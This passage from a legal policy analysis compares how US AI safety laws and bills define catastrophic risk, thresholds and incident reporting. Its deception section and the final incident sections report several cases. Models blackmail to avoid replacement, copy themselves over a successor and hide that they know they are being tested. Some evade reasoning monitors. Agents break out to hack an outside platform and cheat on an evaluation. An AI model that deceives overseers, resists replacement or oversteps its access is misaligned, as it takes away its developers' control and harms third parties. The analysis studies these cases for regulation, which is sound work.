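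The thresholds clause is a documented case of legislators acting on what companies had published. The committee cited two developers' cards as a reason for the amendment and recorded that the author accepted it, and part of the amendment's wording survives in the act. The idea did not begin with Google or OpenAI, since companies had adopted thresholds partly because of METR's proposal and the Seoul commitments. Legislators borrowed the practice of setting thresholds and let each company choose the levels.

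### One test result, two thresholds

The act sets no thresholds, so two companies can get the same test result and have different legal duties. Suppose Company A copies OpenAI's High threshold for biology into its framework, and Company B copies Google's. Google's threshold concerns whether a model's help with scientific work would make a person or group with few resources substantially more able to cause mass casualties than someone who does not use generative AI.

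Each company now runs the same trial on a new model. Volunteers with basic laboratory training attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure, some with the model and some with only the tools available in 2021. Both models improve the volunteers' performance by the same wide margin. The biologists who review the results conclude that either model could help a novice make a known biological agent, but not in a form or quantity that could cause mass casualties.

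| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Meaningful help for novices in creating a known threat | A substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties |
| Has the model reached it? | Yes | No |
| Duties under the company's framework | Strong security during development, and strong safeguards against misuse before release | None from this threshold; more frequent tests and faster mitigations if the model passed an alert threshold |
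| Release without new safeguards | Breaks the framework, and so the act | Complies with both |

Company A could face a civil penalty for releasing its model without protections, while Company B could lawfully release an equally capable model the same day. Both would have to summarise the trial in their transparency reports, so a careful reader might notice that the results were the same.

Real cases would be less clear, because both thresholds depend on judgement. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Company A might therefore argue that a small-scale threat does not count, even though the High threshold does not mention scale. Company B's staff would have to decide what counts as a "substantial" increase.

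The difference would remain even if the July amendment were restored. Company A would have to notify the Attorney General within 15 days, while Company B would not have to send anything. An official comparing the companies by their notices might conclude that only Company A had built a dangerous model, when it had simply set the stricter threshold.

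## The legal definition of catastrophic risk

Most of the duties in the frontier laws depend on the term "catastrophic risk". Under SB 53, a developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments of that risk in its transparency report, and not mislead the public about it. Most of the act therefore does not apply to dangers outside the definition, however serious. Anthropic and OpenAI had defined similar terms in their safety frameworks up to two years before SB 53 passed, but they set the threshold for harm far higher.

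### Thousands of deaths or fifty

| Text | Term | Harm to people | Damage | How the harm must arise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Thousands of deaths, as an example | Hundreds of billions of dollars, as an example | A model directly causes it, and it would not have happened otherwise |
| OpenAI's framework, December 2023 | Catastrophic risk | Severe harm to, or death of, "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Any route; includes existential risk |
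| SB 1047, August 2024 | Critical harm | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, crimes by a model under limited human oversight, or comparable harms |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Severe harm | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | The abilities OpenAI tracks |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | Critical harm | Death or serious injury of 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Weapons, or crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention |
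| SB 53, version of 8 July 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 100 | More than $1 billion | Any of four "dangerous capabilities" |
| SB 53 as signed, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion | Any of three model behaviours |
| RAISE Act as amended, March 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
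| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion | Three behaviours, with a broader weapons clause |

California's damage figure is at most a hundredth of Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Its figure for people is at most a twentieth of the "thousands" in Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's second framework. OpenAI's first framework gave no number of people.

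The definitions differ partly because the texts have different purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote theirs for policies under which they might have to stop developing a model, so they had reason to reserve "catastrophic risk" for extreme cases. California legislators used the term mainly to decide what companies must assess and disclose, so they could include smaller disasters without burdening companies as much.

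Summaries of New York's law differ on the number of people in the definition. *Guide to the RAISE Act*, which covers the bill legislators first passed, gives 100 or more. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses "more than fifty people", and the law firm Wiley quotes the same figure in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Fifty is therefore the correct figure for the law that takes effect in January 2027. Some summaries probably still give 100 because they were based on the earlier bill. Illinois legislators also made catastrophic risk the subject of a developer's framework.

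### The parts of California's definition

Section 22757.11(c) of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains five conditions. A risk is catastrophic only if it meets all of them:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm is large enough: more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses above $1 billion.
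4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material", and it gives no minimum probability. American courts have long used foreseeability in negligence cases, where it generally means what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated. A developer could probably leave out a remote scenario that no serious researcher had proposed, but probably not one that its own tests had revealed. Two companies could still disagree about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster is material.

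"Materially contribute" is a looser causal test than the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, which covered only devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have occurred without it. If a model helped a terrorist group solve one of six technical problems, and the group might eventually have solved it alone, the help could be a material contribution under California's test but would probably not meet Anthropic's. New York's original bill set a narrower liability standard than California's act, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

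The definition also has three exclusions. The first covers risks from information that people could find in much the same form in a public source other than a foundation model. The second covers lawful federal government activity, such as a military operation that uses a frontier model. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This last exclusion adds little, since the definition already requires a material contribution.

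The damage figure excludes falls in the value of shares, which do not count as damage to or loss of property, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York legislators put the same rule in a separate section, and the FRONTIER Act includes it in the definition of "property".

### How "dangerous capability" disappeared

The July 2025 version of SB 53 defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of sufficiently great harm from an incident "involving a dangerous capability", and listed four such capabilities in a separate definition. Developers and academic researchers already used the phrase "dangerous capability". *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper whose authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, recommended testing models for "dangerous capabilities" before deployment.

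On 5 September 2025, legislators removed the separate term, moved its contents into the definition of catastrophic risk, and changed the list. The committee's analysis describes the move as "collapsing" one definition into the other, which suggests that legislators only tidied the text.

| Subject | "Dangerous capability", July 2025 | "Catastrophic risk", as signed |
|---|---|---|
| What the definition refers to | The "capacity" of a model to do something | A model "doing" it |
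| Weapons | Expert-level assistance with creation or release | The same |
| Cyberattacks | A model conducts or assists in one | A model conducts one without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | A model evades its developer or user | The same |
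| Extent of the event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |

The most important change narrowed the definition's coverage of cyberattacks. The July version covered a model that helped a human hacker. The signed act requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, which excludes an attack that a person plans and directs with a model's help. Some developers' own tests are broader than this. Google's Cyber Uplift Level 1, for example, covers help for human attackers. SB 53 would not clearly require a Californian developer to assess that danger unless an attacker might launch a model and then leave it to work alone.

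The list of crimes also became shorter. "Serious or violent felony" is a category in California criminal law that includes arson and kidnapping. A model that burned down buildings might still meet the definition by evading its user's control, but arson alone is no longer enough.

Lowering the number of people from 100 to 50, however, broadened the definition. The committee mentions the new figure in its summary but does not list it as a change or explain it. Legislators may have offered the lower figure in return for the narrower list, although there is no record of such a bargain.

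The act's thresholds clause still refers to "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", but that phrase now leads back to the narrower list.

### Uplift and marginal risk

A chatbot that explains how a virus spreads may only be repeating a textbook. Developers therefore test for uplift, the help a model gives beyond the tools people already have. Academic researchers often use the broader term "marginal risk", the risk a technology adds beyond what already exists.

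Anthropic and OpenAI both built this comparison into their first frameworks. Anthropic measured the increase in risk against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks. OpenAI rated a model's weapons risk "low" if its information was about as useful as existing resources such as the internet.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an experiment that tested the idea on 50 biology experts and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 and the internet, while the others had only the internet. The experts with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Participants worked on tasks covering the stages of making and releasing a biological weapon, and graders scored their answers out of 10.

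With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI called the uplift mild at most and said the study was too small to be conclusive. The study also measured only written answers, so it could not show whether anyone would have succeeded in a laboratory.

A month later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, set out a method for assessing marginal risk. An assessor identifies a threat, establishes how serious it is without the model and what defences exist, and looks for evidence that the model adds risk. The assessor also considers how easily society could defend against the added risk and states the assumptions behind the assessment. The paper found that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk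 of openly released models for several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. Bommasani was later a lead writer of the California report that informed SB 53.

California legislators had used similar reasoning before that paper appeared. The first version of SB 1047, introduced on 7 February 2024, defined a "hazardous capability" partly by whether a harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The version that passed in August excluded information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from other public sources. SB 53 had no such exclusion in July 2025, but legislators added one in September. This was among the changes that the committee attributes to opponents' concerns.

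SB 1047's exclusion depended on what was accessible to an "ordinary person", a phrase that SB 53 omits. If a dangerous method appears only in an obscure doctoral thesis, a developer therefore has a better case for exclusion under SB 53. But the published version must also be "substantially similar" in form to the model's output, so a model that combined scattered facts into a working plan could still create a catastrophic risk, even if each fact was on a public website.

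SB 53 also prevents a developer from using a rival's chatbot as the baseline, because the public source it compares against cannot be a foundation model. Otherwise, every company could measure marginal risk against the most dangerous model already available, and each release could look like a small addition while the total risk kept growing. OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this problem in biology by comparing the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. California's baseline is less stable, because people can post a model's answers on a website, which might then count as a public source.

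"Expert-level assistance" refers to the quality of the help, whereas uplift is the difference the help makes. If a model gave a novice excellent advice that the novice could have found in a library, it would meet the description without providing much uplift. The public-information exclusion restores the comparison with what the novice could have found without the model.

The legislative record does not cite any developer's document for "expert-level assistance" or the exclusion, and the wording does not closely follow Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies. The comparison of a model with other sources is best classed as having a common source, since developers, academics and California's drafters were all using it by February 2024.

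### The FRONTIER Act's wording

The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act keeps California's figures and most of its definition. In the weapons clause, it replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons to the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones.

After the change to "assistance", the clause depends directly on what a model adds, and the help no longer has to be expert-level. A model that supplied one simple but unpublished detail about a pathogen could meet the new description even if its other answers were poor.

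The phrase is also ambiguous. Anyone can use a popular chatbot, so a developer might argue that the chatbot's help is "publicly available". Congress can hardly have intended that reading, because it would exempt the most widely used models. A developer could more plausibly argue that a rival model anyone can download offers the same help. The bill repeats California's exclusion for public information, which does not count another foundation model as a public source. But that exclusion covers only information, and "assistance" could also include writing code or diagnosing a failed experiment. Congress could spare regulators a dispute by adding "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause too.

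Adding cyber weapons to the definition restores much of what California dropped in September 2025. The definition would again cover using a model to build destructive software, even when a person directs every step. But the bill does not define a cyber weapon. Security specialists use many of the same programs for attack and defence, and a program that finds flaws in a company's network may be a weapon or a testing tool depending on who runs it.

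### Three invented incidents

The numerical examples below show the effect of these choices, on the assumption that the developer could have foreseen each incident when it released the model.

In one hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a chain of hospitals and destroys their records and equipment, causing $1.2 billion in damage. The risk of this attack meets California's definition if nobody meaningfully supervised the agent, but not if a criminal directed it throughout. If $300 million of the loss were a fall in the hospital company's share price, that part would not count. The remaining $900 million would be below the threshold, so the risk would qualify only if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured.

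If an agent working alone impersonated executives at 30 companies and persuaded each finance department to transfer $50 million, the thefts would total $1.5 billion. Theft by false pretense is on California's list, but the signed act counts only a single incident, and each fraud is far below the threshold, which is more than $1 billion. The July version would have covered the whole operation because it counted a "scheme, or course of conduct," but legislators deleted those words. Without them, a lawyer could still argue, with more difficulty, that 30 transfers on one night were one incident. At least 21 of the frauds would have to count together, since 20 would total exactly $1 billion.

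In a hypothetical attack, an extremist with little training follows a model's expert-level instructions and releases a chemical agent in a railway station, seriously injuring 40 people but killing nobody. That harm is below SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk, but the definition covers foreseeable harm as well as the actual outcome. If the developer should have foreseen that such an attack could injure 400 people at a busier hour, the model still posed a catastrophic risk.

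The table judges the incidents by their actual size and counts the full $1.2 billion as damage to property.

| Incident | SB 1047 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.2 billion cyberattack, no human supervision | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same attack, directed by a person | Only with precise instructions from the model and a critical infrastructure target | Yes | No | Probably, if the model supplied a cyber weapon |
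| Thirty linked frauds | Probably | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Weapon that injures 40 people | Arguable, since "mass casualties" has no number | No | No | No |

Linked frauds are the clearest gap in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. AI agents can repeat a task many times at little cost, so many moderate losses could realistically add up to a large one. Existing laws on theft and fraud would still apply to the people responsible, but SB 53 would not clearly require a developer to assess the risk beforehand.

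### What developers and legislators each supplied

Developers put "catastrophic risk" at the centre of their frameworks in 2023, while California and New York first legislated on "critical harm". SB 53's drafters then used the developers' term, and New York adopted it with the 2026 amendment. This order is consistent with borrowing, but the phrase is short and much older than the frameworks. The academic essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* was published in 2008, so it is safer to conclude that developers and legislators drew on a common source.

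The three hazards, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, have a similar history. They came from a common source and were already in Biden's 2023 order and in company frameworks. The California Legislature's findings list hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophic risks, and cite the governor's expert report and testimony at hearings as evidence of the advances that might lead to them. The expert report quotes developers' cards as evidence, so the companies helped persuade legislators that these hazards were serious.

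Legislators set the numerical limits independently of developers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures were far higher than those in the bills. xAI's August 2025 framework focused on events causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but New York's first bill and the July version of SB 53 already contained similar figures. SB 1047 had used a lower damage figure of $500 million. Legislators also supplied the criminal-law wording. The first version of SB 1047 covered a model whose autonomous conduct would violate California's Penal Code "if undertaken by a human", and SB 53 and its successors take the same approach.

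Comparing a model with a human criminal lets a statute cover harmful conduct without deciding whether software can be guilty of a crime. But murder and theft depend partly on what the offender intended, so someone applying SB 53 would have to imagine a person doing what the model did and decide what that person intended. An agent that transfers money because it misunderstood an instruction could be judged to have committed theft or to have made a mistake. OpenAI's frameworks avoid this problem because they define severe harm by its size.

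### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the risk was foreseeable, imminent and greater than $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

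To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other department, agency or office could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Independent evaluators would register with the department and periodically examine the companies and their models. A company could pay its evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

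An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft turned the policy proposals the company had promoted since June into legal text. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic wanted to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation". The company also said then that state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as its own proposals. The October draft would override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights.

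Many AI safety advocates thought the draft far too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves instead of obtaining a government licence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so stronger rules would require another act of Congress.

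The court procedure drew equally strong criticism. A judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make a court order restricting a frontier model harder to get than it is under existing law. Hashim did credit Anthropic with good provisions on company security, and with covering containment failures and automated AI research.

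Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied in a social media statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's proposals as a bill, that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic hoped would become law, and that the company would rewrite the section on state laws. He defended a meaningful standard of proof for blocking models as a protection against abuse, but agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

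Cimino said the damage and casualty thresholds came directly from California law, and accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Mowshowitz replied that they had always been a compromise between people worried about AI and an industry that wanted them higher. Mowshowitz thought complaints that the thresholds were too high had been valid from the beginning, and that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face had since strengthened those complaints.

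In California's SB 53, the figures help determine which risks a company must assess and disclose. Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when the government may stop a model, and would also require the danger to be imminent. The figures may not suit this new purpose. The department would have no power under the bill to seek an order against a model expected to kill 40 people, so the model could stay on the market.

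The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model only for an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines using the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The main difference is that the Secretary could decide without first persuading a judge. Cimino also said that the thresholds would not restrict the government's other means of protecting the public. That claim is hard to reconcile with the draft's ban on suspension by any other agency, unless Anthropic's revision narrows the ban as well.

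## Deceptive model behaviour as a reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the California Office of Emergency Services, one of which can occur without anyone being harmed. If a frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, and the deception shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering it. The act's definition of catastrophic risk already includes models that evade control, and the incident clause adds a reporting deadline for one form of evasion.

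### The elements of the clause

The table uses invented events to show what each part of the clause probably covers.

| Words in the clause | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
|---|---|---|
| "deceptive techniques" | An agent edits a log to hide that it switched off a safety check | An agent misreads the settings and wrongly reports that the check is on |
| "against the frontier developer" | It misleads the company's own engineers | It misleads a customer |
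| "to subvert the controls or monitoring" | It disguises a file transfer that its permissions forbid | It exaggerates how well it did a task |
| "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | It does so during ordinary research work | It does so in a test of whether it would |
| "materially increased catastrophic risk" | It was copying its own weights to an outside server | It was hiding a skipped formatting check |

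Legislators did not define "deceptive techniques", so a developer has to infer a model's purpose from its actions and any reasoning it wrote down. A false status report, for example, could be a lie or an ordinary error. The words "to subvert" describe the aim of the deception, which suggests that a failed attempt also counts.

The last condition was not in the July 2025 version of the bill. It appears in the version of 5 September, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The condition is sensible because coding agents sometimes claim to have finished work that they have not, and reporting every such case would make the serious ones hard to find. But it is difficult to apply, because the developer has to decide whether a single instance of concealment makes a disaster on the scale defined in the act materially more likely.

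### The evidence before legislators

In its analysis for the hearing of 16 July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave four examples of models with "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight". Two came from system cards and two from outside research.

The committee's oldest example is the GPT-4 test in which the model told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment. The committee also cited *Frontier Models are Capable of In-Context Scheming*, a study by the testing group Apollo Research, in which a model that was due for replacement copied itself over the new version. In another study, models that were losing at chess sometimes tried to hack the opposing program. The last example, which the committee called "even more troubling", came from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Researchers let the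 model learn that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair, and the model "blackmailed the engineer as a means of self-preservation".

That summary is accurate, but it omits some facts that make the result less alarming and one that makes it more so. The engineer, the affair and the company were fictional, and Anthropic had built the scenario so that the model had to choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with the people who would decide. But when limited to those two choices, it chose blackmail in 84% of runs even when its replacement shared its values, and more often when the replacement did not. A legislator who read only the committee's summary could have taken the blackmail for a single odd event. Anthropic judged overall that such extreme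 actions were rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in its earlier models.

The committee warned members that all of these behaviours came from research settings. It added that experts disagreed considerably about the risk from deceptive AI, partly because the body of evidence was small, "albeit growing".

Few of the examples match the clause. GPT-4 deceived a member of the public, not OpenAI. Claude Opus 4's blackmail was coercion rather than deception, and it made the threat openly. The Apollo study is the closest, because some models in it disabled oversight and then misled the people they took to be their developers. But they did so in tests designed to find out whether they would, which the clause exempts. The evidence therefore supported a general concern about models working against their developers, but included no case that a company would have had to report.

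### Where the wording came from

The deception clause was already in the bill on 8 July, eight days before the hearing for which the committee's staff wrote their analysis. With capability thresholds, by contrast, the staff quoted two cards and the bill's author then agreed to an amendment. On deception, the staff cited the cards in a general chapter on risk but not when they explained the incident list.

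They credited the reporting system to the expert group that Newsom convened, which recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. Senator Wiener likewise said in a press release of 9 July 2025, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that the new provisions drew on the group's recommendations. The group had warned that capable systems "may develop deceptive behaviors", including "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The clause expresses the same idea in different words. Legislators used the phrase about oversight mechanisms elsewhere, in the list of subjects for a safety framework.

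"Subvert" was common in technical research by then. *AI Control*, a 2023 paper from the nonprofit Redwood Research, studied how a developer could use a model safely even if the model was trying to subvert its safeguards. Developers and independent researchers both took up this line of work. The best explanation is therefore that the clause and the cards drew on a common source, although no record shows who drafted the clause. There is documentary evidence that the GPT-4 and Claude cards helped persuade legislators of the risk, but none that either card supplied the wording.

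The condition about increased risk probably has an independent origin. Under SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill, an event was a safety incident only if it "demonstrably increases the risk" of a critical harm. The phrase legislators added to SB 53 in September 2025 closely resembles this test.

### Why the clause exempts evaluations

Without the exemption, a company that tested its models for deception could create a reportable incident every time a test elicited it. Anthropic ran its blackmail scenario many times. If the scenario had involved deceiving Anthropic, and the law had applied without an exemption, the company might have had to report a result it was about to publish anyway. A company that never ran such tests would have had nothing to report. The law would have discouraged the research that legislators were relying on, and state officials would have had to separate real incidents from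 staged ones.

The exemption covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Suppose a company tests how well a model writes software, and the model secretly disables a monitor so that it can copy the answers. Because the company designed the test to measure programming, the exemption would not apply, and the company would have to report the deception if it also showed a material increase in catastrophic risk.

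The exemption also applies only to deception, so if a model escaped from a deception test and injured someone, the developer would still have to report a loss of control.

### Models that recognise tests

The wording depends on a clear difference between evaluation and ordinary use. That difference is getting harder to rely on, because models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

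Anthropic published one such finding on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. According to its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

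The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Recent models that the institute told to escape from weak simulated test environments also evaded a monitor more often, if the monitor could see only their actions. The institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

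These findings matter to the clause because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test can pass every evaluation for deception. The first sign of deception would then come in real use, where the exemption does not apply, and the developer would have to report it within 15 days of discovering it. But SB 53 sets no standard for how closely developers must monitor their models, so one with poor monitoring could honestly have nothing to report while a more careful one reported several incidents.

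A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real task as a test, and it might disable a real safeguard as a result. The exemption would not apply, because the clause depends on the actual context and not on what the model believed. That seems right, since the safeguard is disabled whatever the model believed.

The hardest cases may arise when developers try to get honest results from models that recognise tests. A company can make its tests look more like ordinary work, or place an opportunity to misbehave inside a real project. If the model misbehaves, the company could call the whole project an evaluation. If the model also deceives the company's engineers about something they had not planned, part of the deception is arguably exempt and part is not. SB 53 does not specify where to draw the line. A company could reduce the uncertainty by recording in advance what each test is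 for and when it begins and ends, though the act does not require this.

Officials could also read the exemption more simply, as covering any deception in a situation the developer chose to create. That reading would fit the exemption's purpose, but it would also cover a model that hides a dangerous ability during a planned test of that ability. The present wording handles this case better because the test was designed to measure the ability, not to elicit deception.

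### Three versions of the incident list

Legislators narrowed the deception clause less than the rest of the list. The table compares the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July summary of the bill with the signed act and the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act.

| Subject | SB 53, version of 8 July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft | Always an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always an incident |
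| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| Loss of control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always an incident |
| Deceiving the developer, outside a test for it | Always an incident | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same as SB 53 as signed |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief |
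| Who receives the report | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |

Suppose an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model, and the developer discovers the theft at noon on 10 March. Whoever holds the weights can now run the model without the developer's safeguards, but so far nobody has been hurt.

Under the July version of SB 53, the developer would have had until 25 March to tell the Attorney General. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would have until noon on 13 March to tell the Under Secretary. Under the signed act, it has no duty to report the theft. If the thieves later used the model in an attack that injured someone, the theft would become an incident, and the developer would have 15 days to report it after finding out. It might never find out, because thieves have no reason to say which model they used.

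The signed act's emergency deadline does not fill this gap. A developer has 24 hours to alert the authorities if a critical safety incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". But a theft of model weights is not a critical safety incident until somebody has died or been injured, so the act, read literally, requires no warning before then. Other laws might require one, and a developer is free to call the police.

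The injury condition is also hard to reconcile with the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA, in which legislators wrote that authorities need timely reports to learn about emerging as well as existing risks. The committee attributed the narrower list to the concerns of the bill's opponents but did not record their arguments.

Some limit is defensible, because "unauthorized access" could describe an employee who opened the wrong folder, and none of the three texts defines "loss of control". Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might have to report an agent that kept running for a few seconds after an engineer told it to stop. Legislators made deception reportable only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. Applying the same requirement to the other categories would have excluded such trivial cases while still covering the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Legislators instead chose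 to require actual injury, which is easier to verify but comes too late for the report to serve as a warning.

### Incident reporting since January 2026

Developers and members of the public file reports through an online portal. The California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the portal's official page, lists two kinds of confidential submission: reports of critical safety incidents and developers' summaries of the risks from internal use. The page links to the text of the law but gives no examples of a reportable incident. A report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use.

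California has not published how many incident reports it has received, and the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The first official figures will come in an anonymised summary, which the Office of Emergency Services must send to the Legislature and the governor each year from 1 January 2027.

In the best-known incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Wiener told Pho that Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing the narrower SB 53.

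Most of the list did not apply. The escape was not a reportable loss of control because nobody was injured. The July 2025 version would probably have covered it if the attack caused Hugging Face financial loss, and the FRONTIER Act would cover it even without any loss.

It is less clear whether the deception clause applies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reported that the models exploited a security flaw, communicated with one another through message boards and looked for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Breaking through a control is not necessarily deceptive, but hiding the escape from OpenAI would be. An evaluation is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception just because models try to cheat on it. The state could still have concluded that the agents did not deceive OpenAI,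 or that the attack did not show a material increase in catastrophic risk. Its reasoning on the clause is not public, so other developers have little guidance.

According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, and none of them triggered the law. OpenAI later described six further cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The public knows about these events because the companies chose to announce them.

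On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This closely fits the Hugging Face attack. The definition requires neither injury nor deception, so it would cover events that the act misses. But it protects only outsiders, so it would not cover a model that secretly disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching another company's systems. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get round internal controls.

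An executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed pointed out that large companies could absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason for the request as well as a safety one. If legislators adopt OpenAI's definition, it will be a clear, documented case of borrowing in which the developer supplied the legal wording directly instead of through a system card.

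Newsom responded in September by ordering state agencies to develop new safety plans. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting, independently verified plans for containing and shutting down models, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. A week earlier, Singer and colleagues had also concluded in *Trust but Verify* that California needed to ensure it received enough information about serious incidents.

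These are proposals, and the 2025 definition is still in force. California's governor justified them by citing "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from test environments and exploited flaws in outside platforms. If the state treats these incidents as it treated the Hugging Face attack, the first annual summary in 2027 may include hardly any of them.

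## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

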